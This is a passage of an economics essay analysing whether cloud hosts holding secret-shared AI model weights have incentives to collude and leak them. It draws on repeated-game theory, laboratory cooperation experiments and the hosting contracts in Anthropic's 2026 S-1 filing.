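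With 40 points for cooperation, a player who defects gains 10 points at once and, if the partner then defects for good, loses 15 in every later round. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if δ is at least 10/(10 + 15), or 0.4. This is the formula g/(g + π) that gives the lowest discount factor for an honest host. The last two columns give the percentage of opening moves that were cooperative:

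| Points each for cooperating | Lowest δ in theory | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Students cooperated more when the future mattered more, as the theory predicts. In the only combination where cooperation could not be an equilibrium (32 points and δ = 0.5), the cooperation rate fell from 29 percent in early games to under 6 percent after more than 100 rounds. But meeting the theoretical condition did not ensure cooperation. With 40 points and δ = 0.5, the condition was comfortably met, yet students defected in four out of five opening moves.

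One reason is that a player can't be sure what the partner will do. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also calculated the minimum δ at which cooperation is the better choice if the partner is equally likely to defect throughout or to cooperate until betrayed. This minimum is 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 for the three payoffs. Cooperation rose with experience from 47 to 71 percent where δ met this stricter condition, but fell from 31 to 22 percent where it met only the basic one. A host that fears the other two will leak the weights without it has a similar reason to doubt that honesty will pay.

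The same economists later pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016). In the first round of their seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated where cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 14 percent where it could not. At δ = 0.9, the value in the running example, cooperation could be an equilibrium in every case, but its rate ranged from 30 to 87 percent depending on the payoffs.

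Experience also strengthened the effect of δ. In the survey's estimates for one set of payoffs, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a player's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth. Players apparently need practice to learn how much future payoffs are worth. Hosts won't get that practice with leaking, but they can pay analysts to calculate what their future income is worth.

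We can infer little about companies from the exact percentages. The students in the 2011 experiment earned about $26 each, dealt anonymously with strangers and risked no lawsuit or criminal charge. They could also defect alone, whereas a host in a 2-of-3 scheme has to find a partner first. Both differences should make leaks rarer than defections in the laboratory. The direction of the results is more likely to apply to companies, because it held across many experiments with different payoffs and procedures.

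A developer also needs hosts to cooperate much more reliably than any of these groups did. Even on the most favourable terms in the 2011 experiment, students defected in 15 percent of their opening moves, and they could start afresh in the next game. A developer can't undo a leak, so it should want V to be well above g.

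## What hosting contracts put at risk

A host caught leaking does not necessarily lose all its future hosting profit. If the developer has promised to pay a minimum for seven years whether or not it uses the host's machines, the host may collect that money even after a leak. Only the forfeitable profit, which is the profit the developer can take away, should be compared with g.

A longer contract therefore increases the profit the host can expect, but it can also prevent the developer from withholding that profit.

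### The same profit under different contracts

Each host in the running example earns $1 billion a year and would get $3 billion from a leak. Suppose the developer notices a leak at once and knows who is responsible, but can stop paying only when the contract allows it.

Under a five-year contract that guarantees all of the host's profit, V is $3.69 billion if nobody expects a renewal. The host would still collect all of this if it leaked on the first day. A host that is sure of renewal would also risk losing the payments after the fifth year, which are worth 0.9⁵ × $9 billion, or $5.31 billion, today. That loss is enough to deter it, and would be even if it thought renewal only 57 percent likely.

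If either side can leave on 90 days' notice, a host that leaks the weights can lose nearly all of its future profit from the contract. Even if it expected the arrangement to last, it would keep only one more quarter's profit after a leak. But the developer may also leave for ordinary reasons, such as a cheaper offer elsewhere. If the chance of that is above about 15 percent a year, for example 20 percent, the host expects so little future profit that it would rather leak.

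A rolling contract is a compromise in which the two sides add a year every year, so that the host always has, say, three guaranteed years left. After a leak, the developer stops renewing, and the host collects three more payments but loses all later ones.

| Contract | V | Forfeitable profit |
|---|---|---|
| Five guaranteed years, no renewal expected | $3.69 billion | Nothing |
| Five guaranteed years, renewal certain | $9.00 billion | $5.31 billion |
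| 90 days' notice, both sides expected to stay | $9.00 billion | $8.76 billion |
| 90 days' notice, 20% yearly chance of ending anyway | $2.57 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Rolling, three guaranteed years left | $9.00 billion | $6.56 billion |

With guaranteed payments and a certain renewal, the risk of a leak is highest just after signing, when the contract protects the most profit from forfeiture. A ten-year guarantee leaves $3.14 billion forfeitable at signing, which is barely enough to deter a leak, while an eleven-year guarantee leaves $2.82 billion, which is too little. A rolling contract avoids most of the change in forfeitable profit over the contract's term. It can guarantee up to ten years at a time if the developer is certain to catch a leak, but only three if the chance of catching it is one in two.

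Guarantees can do more harm than the table suggests because developers usually promise a minimum payment, not a minimum profit. In an earlier version of the example, the developer paid a host $8 billion a year for machines the host could have rented to others for $7 billion. Suppose the contract guarantees $7.5 billion a year and the developer leaves after a leak. The host then collects $7.5 billion from the developer and $7 billion from new tenants, which is $6.5 billion a year more than if the developer had stayed. A contract can prevent this by crediting the new rent to the developer.

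A better answer is to keep the guaranteed payments but end them after a leak. Hosts and their lenders want the guarantee because it protects them against a drop in the developer's demand, and an honest host gives up very little by accepting this exception, though how little depends on the wording. If the developer has to prove that the host took part, the clause may rarely apply, because leaks are hard to trace. If the clause covers any leak of the host's share, including theft by outsiders, the host carries some risk that it can't fully control. A 1 percent chance of such a leak each year would lower V from $9 billion to a little over $8 billion, and lenders would presumably charge something for the risk too.

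### What Anthropic has promised its hosts

The best public evidence on such contracts comes from Anthropic's Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2. Its hosts don't hold secret shares, so the contracts only show the terms that a large developer and its suppliers agree to today.

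The guaranteed sums are enormous. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimums in the amended filing, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, sets out the terms for leaving:

| Host | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly average | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
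| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | The same for Microsoft, or capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | 90 days' notice, after an initial period |

The Microsoft minimum had risen to $47.2 billion by the final prospectus of November 19, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

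Anthropic owes the first three minimums "regardless of actual usage", so if it spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Even if it stopped sending its models to Google now, it would still owe Google about $16.5 billion a year until July 2033. It could also keep using Google's machines for less sensitive work, which would protect its next model without reducing Google's income.

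Whether a leak would release Anthropic from a hosting contract depends on what counts as a breach and as a remedy. Anthropic could argue that nobody can remedy a leak, since the weights are already out. A host might reply that it has dismissed the employees responsible and repaired its security. Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the clause, because the cloud contracts aren't among the exhibits Rijo describes, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements that are.

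If the breach clause didn't cover a leak, the threat would depend mostly on renewal. As a rough estimate, suppose that one-eighth of the average spending is hosting profit, as in the example with $8 billion of revenue and $1 billion of profit, and that each host expects the same business to continue after its contract ends. At the end of 2026, the profit after expiry would be worth about $9.3 billion to Google, $4.6 billion to Amazon and $3.8 billion to Microsoft. All three exceed the $3 billion from a leak in the running example. If each host thought renewal only 50 percent likely, only Google's would still exceed that amount. Business above the minimum would add to these sums, because Anthropic can withdraw it at any time.

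Minimum payments also overstate what a developer would spend on shared custody, because these contracts cover training as well as serving customers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes the Amazon capacity as being for both. Zinner puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and only about a quarter of those costs went on serving customers. A company that hosts ordinary training also has the readable weights on its machines, so it can leak them without a partner.

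### A contract that either side can end

Of the four contracts, the one with SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, is the easiest for Anthropic to end. Its terms have changed since SpaceX first published them. In June 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with Anthropic's October filing, which puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can now give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic could end the first by early April and the second by the end of May.

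On paper, this puts far more at risk than the guaranteed contracts do. But SpaceX has told the SEC that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because advanced computing is scarce, and that it could instead use the machines for its own models. If that is true, π is close to zero, however large the monthly payment is. SpaceX was explaining why it didn't have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic. By the third quarter, one customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that this customer was Anthropic.

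SpaceX has found other tenants. In September it signed a contract worth $1.11 billion a month, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). It would need nearly three more contracts of that size to replace its income from Anthropic.

SpaceX's loss would depend heavily on how much those tenants paid. If they paid 10 percent less than Anthropic, SpaceX would lose about $3.7 billion a year. Three such yearly losses are worth $9.1 billion at the running example's discount factor. If they paid the same, SpaceX would lose only the income it missed while the machines stood empty. That loss could still be large at $3.1 billion a month, but the notice period gives SpaceX 90 paid days to find another tenant. A short notice period makes the developer's threat work faster and gives the host less time to avoid the loss.

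Contracts like SpaceXAI's are the exception in the filing. Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers total about $895.4 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the part that Anthropic or a supplier can terminate, or that depends on conditions such as financing, at $213.8 billion, or 24 percent.

### Would the developer carry out the threat?

A right to leave deters a host only if the host expects the developer to use it. By the time the developer discovers a leak, dropping the host won't restore control of the weights. The developer's remaining reasons to leave are to protect its next model and to show other hosts that it keeps its word, and it has to weigh these against the cost of moving.

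Suppose each leak costs the developer $20 billion, and a host that has leaked once has a one-in-ten chance each year of being involved in another leak. Keeping that host then costs the developer an average of $2 billion a year. If moving to another host has a one-time cost of $4 billion, the move pays for itself within three years. The developer's threat to leave is then believable, as long as another host is available.

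Anthropic may not be able to replace a host's computing capacity at present, because the machines may not exist yet. Cape Fear Advisors observe that Anthropic can give notice to SpaceXAI from January 2027, but expects to pay for nearly all of the $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable capacity only after September 2027. Money is not the main obstacle, since Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before it sold shares to the public. It already pays extra for computing at short notice, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it named this expense as one of the two main causes of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

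Losing a host without a replacement could be very expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. If revenue fell in proportion to computing, losing capacity that costs $3.1 billion a month would reduce its monthly revenue by about $5.3 billion. Anthropic would probably cut training before it turned customers away, so the immediate loss should be smaller, but its next model would arrive later.

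A shortage of computing therefore weakens deterrence in two ways, because the host would lose less if the developer left and the developer is less likely to leave. A glut has the opposite effects. Contract terms that deter a leak when signed in a glut may not deter one two years later if computing has become scarce.

The largest hosts also sell the developer's models to their own customers. Cloud marketplaces, the online shops where cloud companies sell other firms' software, brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A developer that breaks with a cloud company may lose many of the customers it reached through that company's marketplace. The cloud company would also lose its earnings from those sales, which count toward its forfeitable profit if the developer can withdraw the model.

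With secret sharing, dropping colluding hosts can interrupt the service. A leak in a 2-of-3 scheme needs two hosts. If the developer drops both, the remaining host can't run the model alone, so the service stops until a new host is ready. The developer can drop k colluders without an interruption only if at least k honest hosts are left, so n must be at least 2k. A 2-of-4 scheme meets this condition, but in the running example, adding a fourth host makes deterrence fail when five payments are left, unless the developer somewhat raises the total profit it pays.

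### Punishments that both sides want to call off

The threat of a permanent ban is credible in the sense used earlier, because neither side gains by departing from it alone. But if the developer needs the capacity and the host wants the business, both would do better by agreeing to lift the ban after a leak. A host that expects such an agreement has little reason to fear the ban.

Farrell and Maskin studied this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position where they would all prefer another position that the same equilibrium allows. Permanent punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails this test because both players would rather go back to cooperating. They can sustain cooperation with a different punishment, in which the cheat must keep cooperating for a while as the victim defects.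 The victim gains from this, so it doesn't want to stop early, and the cheat accepts it to return to mutual cooperation afterwards.

For hosting, the closest equivalent is a payment from the host to the developer. Suppose a host that leaks must pay the developer $5 billion before it receives shares of another model. Returning to honest custody is worth $9 billion to the host, so it would pay, and the developer would rather collect the money than waive it. The payment deters a $3 billion leak if the chance of catching the host is at least 60 percent. If the payment were close to $9 billion, a one-in-three chance would be enough, the same as for a permanent ban.

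The host has to pay the $5 billion before it receives new shares. If it could work off the debt through lower fees while already holding them, it could leak the next model on the first day. Its punishment would just start again, and it would lose nothing more. The developer could threaten a permanent ban for a second leak, but both sides might want to call that off as well.

A host that denies leaking will be reluctant to pay billions of dollars, since paying would look like an admission. Its lenders might object too. It is easier for the developer to keep money the host has posted in advance than to collect it later.

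### Coming back under another name

Exclusion also fails if the host can return through another company. A large cloud company can't plausibly pretend to be somebody else, but its owners could sell a data centre to a new company, or a smaller host could rent its machines to a company that the developer still trusts. The trusted company wouldn't have to deceive anyone, because cloud companies already rent capacity from others, as Sean notes Microsoft does. The banned host might therefore end up running the same machines on the trusted company's behalf.

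In the running example, only a ban of four years or more would deter a host from leaking the weights. A host that returns after a year loses just one payment, worth $0.9 billion today. The developer can make it harder to return by requiring every host to disclose who owns and operates its machines, and by forbidding hosts to move their shares to other companies' sites without permission.

The developer could also make every newcomer pay to join. If joining costs $3 billion, a host gains nothing by leaking and coming back as a new company. As with the fine, the newcomer has to pay before it receives any shares of the weights, because otherwise it could leak, disappear and join again. But honest newcomers have to pay too, so fewer companies will apply, and with fewer possible replacements, the developer will find it harder to drop a host.

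### Hosts that own part of the developer

A leak would hurt some hosts financially even if the developer kept paying them, because they own part of the developer. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares "are primarily strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After the share sale in November, Google owned 13.4 percent of the company and Amazon owned 14.6 percent. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more shares to the extent that a 12 percent ownership cap allows. Without the cap, it would own 23.6 percent.

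These holdings are much larger than any plausible hosting profit. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. At the offering price of $83 a share, Google's Anthropic shares were worth about $147 billion, and Amazon's shares and remaining notes about $289 billion. If a leak lowered Anthropic's share price by 2 percent, Google would lose about $3 billion. Amazon would lose about the same amount if the price fell by 1 percent.

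If a host owns a fraction s of the developer and a leak lowers the developer's market value by D, the host loses sD on top of its forfeitable profit. It loses sD even if nobody traces the leak, because any drop in the developer's share price after stolen weights appear in public hurts every shareholder. The stake also continues to deter the host after its hosting contract ends.

Owning shares in the developer is a weaker deterrent against private use. If the host studies the model quietly and takes no customers from the developer, D may be close to zero. A host could also sell its shares before a leak. The shares that suppliers bought alongside the public offering have no lock-up (an agreement not to sell for a set period), although large sales shortly before a leak would attract attention. A small stake also deters little, because it limits what the host can lose. Microsoft paid $1 billion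 for shares in that sale and can't lose more than that on them.

Ownership can also make the developer less willing to leave. In October Zinner described up to $15 billion of further financing, which Amazon would provide in stages as Anthropic reached computing capacity targets under the two companies' commercial agreements. If Anthropic left Amazon's cloud, it would probably stop reaching those targets and lose any financing Amazon had not yet paid. This reluctance to leave may not matter much with Amazon, whose stake already gives it a strong reason to keep the weights secret. It would matter more with a host that lent the developer money but owned few of its shares.

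### Hosts that compete with the developer

SpaceX hosts Anthropic while building language models that compete with Claude, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. Google is in the same position. Besides using stolen weights for its own models, a competitor may win customers from the weakened developer. Let m be the part of the developer's loss that the host's own AI business gains, and F the hosting profit that the host expects to lose, allowing for the chance that nobody catches it. The host stays honest if

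g + mD ≤ F + sD.

If m is larger than s, the host gains more as a competitor than it loses as a shareholder, so its incentive to leak grows with the damage. Suppose a leak would lower the developer's value by $50 billion. A host with Google's 13.4 percent stake would lose $6.7 billion on its shares. If its own models captured a fifth of the $50 billion, it would gain $10 billion, and together these effects would raise the payoff from leaking by $3.3 billion. If they captured a tenth, the payoff would fall by $1.7 billion. A competitor with no stake would keep the whole gain.

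The size of m depends on what the host does with the weights. If the host published them, its customers could switch to the free copy as easily as the developer's could. A host that competes with the developer would therefore normally prefer to use the weights privately, which is also the hardest use to notice.

A competing host may also have less hosting profit to lose, because it can use the developer's machines for its own models instead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) mentions another weakness of the SpaceXAI contract: either side can leave on 90 days' notice. A host that already plans to take its machines back has given up the future income from the developer, so it loses nothing more if the developer ends the contract.

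## The last period of a hosting contract

Once a host has received the last payment on a fixed contract and expects no renewal, V is zero, so the condition g ≤ V fails for any leak that pays the host anything. Better detection doesn't help, because the developer has no payments left to withhold. Lawsuits, prosecution and any shares the host owns in the developer may still deter it from leaking.

The danger also continues after the contract ends. A host can copy its share on the first day and keep the copy for years, and the copy still works with any other share from the same set.

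### Why a host waits

For a host in the running example, leaking after one more payment is worth $3.6 billion today, against $3 billion for leaking now. Delaying the leak lowers its value by $0.3 billion but brings in a payment worth $0.9 billion. Waiting is worth more every year until the payments run out, so the host does best to collect them all and then leak.

In general, waiting another year pays if δ(π + g) is more than g, which is the same as

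g < δπ/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is V for an open-ended relationship, $9 billion in the example, and doesn't depend on the number of payments left. If the leak is worth less than $9 billion, a host with no end date never leaks. With a fixed contract, future profit only delays the leak until after the last payment.

Raising the fee π from $1 billion to $5 billion would give the host more reason to wait for each payment, but the host would still leak after the last one. The delay benefits the developer, because a leak that would cost it $20 billion today would cost only $11.8 billion in today's money if it came five years later, and less if the weights had lost value by then.

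The hosts' contracts need not all end at the same time. If host A's contract is over and host B's is open-ended, the two would together gain $6 billion by leaking but lose $9 billion, so A can't offer B enough to take part. If B's contract also has an end date, this is true only while B has at least eleven payments left. Once two contracts have run out, neither host has any hosting income to lose. A developer could therefore stagger its contracts, but real ones aren't always well spaced. For example, Anthropic's minimum commitments to Microsoft and Google end in June and July of 2033.

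### Leaking before the others do

If host A waits, the other two hosts might leak first and leave it with neither a buyer nor a contract. If A puts the chance of this at q per year, waiting a year is worth (1 − q) × $3.6 billion. Leaking now is better if q is above about 17 percent. If A expected to keep its contract after the others leaked, the threshold would be about 22 percent.

A known end can create this fear by itself. Suppose the three hosts agree to wait for the last payment, then leak together and divide the $6 billion equally. A year before the end, with one payment to come, each host expects 0.9 × ($1 billion + $2 billion), or $2.7 billion, from waiting. Any two hosts together expect $5.4 billion from waiting but could get $6 billion by leaking immediately without the third, so the agreement breaks down a year early.

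A plan that includes only A and B is no more stable. A year before the end, B expects $3.6 billion from the plan, and C, who gets only the last hosting payment, expects $0.9 billion. C can offer to leak with B immediately and let B keep $4.5 billion of the $6 billion, which leaves both better off.

Hosts that foresee this will expect the leak a year before the end, and the same calculation then applies to the year before that. In theory, repeating this reasoning leads the hosts to leak on the day they receive their shares. Higher hosting profit would help, because if each host earned at least $1.33 billion a year, the three could agree to wait and no two would gain by leaking first. A 3-of-3 threshold would also remove the race, because no two hosts could leak without the third.

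More hosts would probably make the fear worse. With three hosts and a threshold of two, each host has to worry about one pair that doesn't include it, but with five hosts it has to worry about six. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, kept the minimum discount factor for cooperation the same and still found that cooperation in laboratory games fell as the number of players grew. Their games had no fixed end, so the evidence is only indirect.

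### How the contract unravels

A developer that expects hosts to leak the weights after the last payment can't prevent this by ending the contract a year sooner. That would make the previous year the last one, and by the backward induction described earlier, the same reasoning repeats until the developer never hands out the shares at all. Ending early is an especially weak defence for secret-shared weights because the hosts may have kept copies of their shares, so it only brings forward the date when they have no more hosting income to lose.

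The reasoning depends on strong assumptions. Everyone has to know the final date, and know that the others know it. Everyone has to be certain that every host would leak for any gain, however small. The hosts must have nothing else to lose when the contract ends, and the last period must have only one possible outcome. Finally, all of them must follow every step of the reasoning and always choose the best option. Economists have shown that cooperation can survive when any one of these assumptions is dropped, although not all of these results carry over to hosting.

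### An uncertain end date

Neyman, in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that players can cooperate in a finite game if the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge. Many business relationships end at a time nobody knew in advance, because a negotiation fails or a cheaper supplier appears. As long as the end could always be more than a few years away, a host has future profit to protect.

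However, hosts usually learn in advance that a contract is ending. If the developer has to give 90 days' notice, a host that receives the notice has about $250 million of profit left to lose, compared with the $3 billion it could make from a leak. A host that plans to leave knows the end date first. Uncertainty about the end date may protect the weights for years, but only until the host learns that it is losing the business.

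An open-ended relationship can unravel too. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example with infinitely many rounds. In each round, two players get 2 each if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. The discount factor starts high and falls towards ½. Late in the game, a player who defects gains 3 at once and loses future income worth only about 2, so the players will defect at that stage. Because they foresee this, they never cooperate. If the defector gets 4 instead of 5, cooperation can survive.

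The same could happen to a host that expects its business with the developer to become steadily riskier. If its discount factor falls from 0.9 towards 0.7, its V falls towards $2.33 billion and at some point drops below the $3 billion the host would gain from a leak, even though nobody has set an end date.

### Other business

Benoît and Krishna suggest thinking of any repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can last if the players still have enough to lose in the end-game, whether it is long or short. For a host, the most obvious thing to lose is business that continues after it stops holding a share.

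Some of that business may come from the same developer. If the developer also rents ordinary machines from the host and would cancel after a leak, an open-ended rental that earns the host $333 million a year is worth $3 billion. That is just enough to deter a leak if the developer is sure to catch it at once. If the developer has an even chance of catching it after two years, the rental has to earn $823 million a year. The rental also has to continue well beyond the custody contract, because if both end on the same day, the host has no rental income left to lose.

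A host may also fear for its reputation with other customers. Suppose a large cloud company earns $10 billion a year from its other customers, which is worth $90 billion if those relationships are open-ended. If the leak had an even chance of being exposed after two years, the company would have to expect to lose about 8 percent of that business for the leak to be unprofitable. Other AI developers would have good reason to leave a host that had sold a competitor's model, though a shop that rents a web server might not care. This deterrent therefore works best on a host with many customers who also need it to keep secrets, and hardly at all on a small host that depends on one developer.

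### Hosts that are honest by disposition

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how a small doubt about whether one player is selfish can sustain cooperation. In their model, the second player believes the first may be committed to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A selfish first player has good reason to imitate this strategy, because an unprovoked defection would reveal its selfishness and both players would defect from then on.

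The number of rounds in which anyone defects then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is. Even if the second player knows that the first is selfish, both may still cooperate until near the end if the first isn't sure that the second knows.

That limit can be high. Suppose each player gets 1 per round when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 while the cooperator loses 0.5. If the chance of a committed opponent is 10 percent, the proof guarantees cooperation only while more than 53 rounds remain, and only in equilibria that the players could not both improve on. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are higher than necessary, but five yearly payments are far too few for the theorem to guarantee any cooperation.

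In any case, the selfish player still defects near the end. A selfish host would behave well while it had payments to protect and leak after the last one. At that stage only hosts that really are honest protect the weights. The threshold makes them more useful, because a dishonest host needs a dishonest partner. If the hosts' characters are independent of each other, the chance that enough of them are willing to leak is:

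| Chance that each host is honest | At least two of three are willing | All three are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 73% |
| 40% | 65% | 22% |
| 70% | 22% | 3% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.1% |

If each host is 90 percent likely to be honest, a leak that costs the developer $20 billion has an expected cost of $560 million in a 2-of-3 scheme. If shared custody is worth more than that to the developer, it would still hire the hosts for a known final year, and the unravelling would never start. A small chance of honesty reduces the expected cost much less. The calculation also assumes that each host's honesty is independent of the others', but a government could order several hosts in its territory to hand over their shares.

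### Two possible endings

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, found another way to sustain cooperation when the last round can end in either a good or a bad equilibrium for each player. The players can treat the good equilibrium as a reward for earlier cooperation and the bad one as a punishment. Neither requires anyone to make a sacrifice in the last round, so the threat is credible. If the game is long enough, almost any average payoff is possible, provided each player gets at least what it could secure for itself.

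The last period of a hosting contract has several equilibria. No host can leak the weights alone, so all three may keep their shares to themselves, or two may leak together. But hosts that take part in a leak do better than they would without one, and the developer can't use a leak to reward honesty.

The developer would need another ending that it could vary without making itself worse off. For instance, it might have two equally good bidders for its next contract and prefer the one with a clean record. The prospect of winning would deter a bidder from leaking before the award if that prospect was worth at least $3 billion to it, but the loser would then no longer have this reason not to leak. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, also warn that such equilibria may not survive if the players can renegotiate. If the host that leaked turns out to be the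 better bidder, the developer may hire it anyway.

### Hosts that settle for nearly the best

Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, dropped the assumption that firms always choose the most profitable option. If firms are content to come close to it, a cartel can last for any length of time in an industry whose lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, because they won't cheat at the end for a little extra profit.

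With five payments left, honesty is worth $3.69 billion to a host, and leaking after the last payment adds $1.77 billion. With fifty payments left, the final leak adds only $15 million to almost $9 billion, so a host might well ignore it when signing the contract. By the last day, however, the host stands to gain $3 billion by leaking and nothing by staying honest. Benoît and Krishna make this criticism of near-best behaviour in general, since a loss that is small compared with the whole game can be large compared with what is left of it.

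### What people do when they know the last round

Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to knowing when a game will end, though more slowly than backward induction implies. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, had 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, play a single long prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. A quarter of the students knew the game would last exactly 22 rounds. The rest knew only that it would last at least 22 rounds, in some cases with a random draw to decide whether it continued.

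Students who knew when the game would end cooperated 42 percent of the time, against 51 to 61 percent in the other groups. With ten pairs in each group, those differences could easily be due to chance. But cooperation among students who knew the end fell significantly in rounds 20 to 22, with no comparable drop in the other groups. The published version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2012), suggests that people may need to play the whole game several times before backward induction has much effect.

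Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave students at New York University that practice. Each student played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Both players got 51 points if they cooperated and 39 if they both defected. A student who defected against a cooperator got 63 points when the temptation to defect was weak and 87 when it was strong.

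The second column below gives the lowest chance of having a cooperative partner at which a student would find cooperating worth the risk. The calculation considers only two plans, always defecting or cooperating until the partner defects.

| Game | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
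|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Four rounds, weak temptation | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Eight rounds, weak temptation | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Hardly any students cooperated in the last round once they had some experience, even in the games that began with the most cooperation. Most learned to cooperate up to a certain round and defect from then on. The best reply to a partner who will defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6, so cooperation gradually broke down earlier. In the eight-round game with weak temptation, the most common round for the breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Hosts that fear a leak by the others would have the same reason to leak earlier.

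Students cooperated at similar rates in the two games in the middle of the table because the risk of cooperating was the same relative to the reward. The longer game takes twice as many steps of backward reasoning, so this is evidence against the idea that a long contract is safe because its end is too far away for hosts to reason back from.

Students also seem to anticipate how a known end affects behaviour. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players' expectations were generally accurate, and how they expected behaviour to change over time depended on whether the game had a known end.

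Earlier experiments seemed to give conflicting results on the effect of experience. In 1986 Selten and Stoecker reported that players learned to defect earlier. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues, reported that the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 to round 5.5 of ten. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and found that beginners' erratic play explained much of the conflict. Beginners often defect early and then go back to cooperating. As they settle on a steadier plan, their first defection comes later, even though cooperation finally breaks down earlier.

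Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate many more games. Cooperation soon fell below 10 percent in three of the four games. In the eight-round game with weak temptation, more than 80 percent of simulated players still cooperated in the first round after 1,000 games.

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment. Over 20 weekdays, 94 people recruited online played up to 400 games of ten rounds each. For about a week, the first defection came earlier and earlier in the game, and then its timing stabilized. Almost 40 percent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, although they earned less than the others as a result. In simulations, defection moved back to the first round if fewer than about 10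 percent of players behaved like this. When 40 percent did, the selfish players most often waited until round nine to defect.

Players cooperated in more than 84 percent of their choices, but at least four out of five games still contained a defection, usually near the end. This should give a developer little comfort, because one leak is enough to lose the weights, even if the hosts kept them secret for the first eight years out of ten. If 40 percent of hosts were honest in the way these players were, a 2-of-3 scheme would still have a 65 percent chance of containing at least two hosts willing to leak after the last payment.

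### Suppliers with more or less future business

Evidence from real companies is closer to the hosting case, though the companies faced much smaller temptations. Gil and Marion (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting*, studied firms that bid to build highways in California and hire subcontractors for part of the work. Bidders that had worked more with their subcontractors submitted lower bids and were more likely to enter an auction. The advantage disappeared at times and in areas with little highway work to come. A long record of working together apparently helped only while the firms expected more business. A developer should therefore be cautious about relying on a host's ten good years if the contract is about to end.

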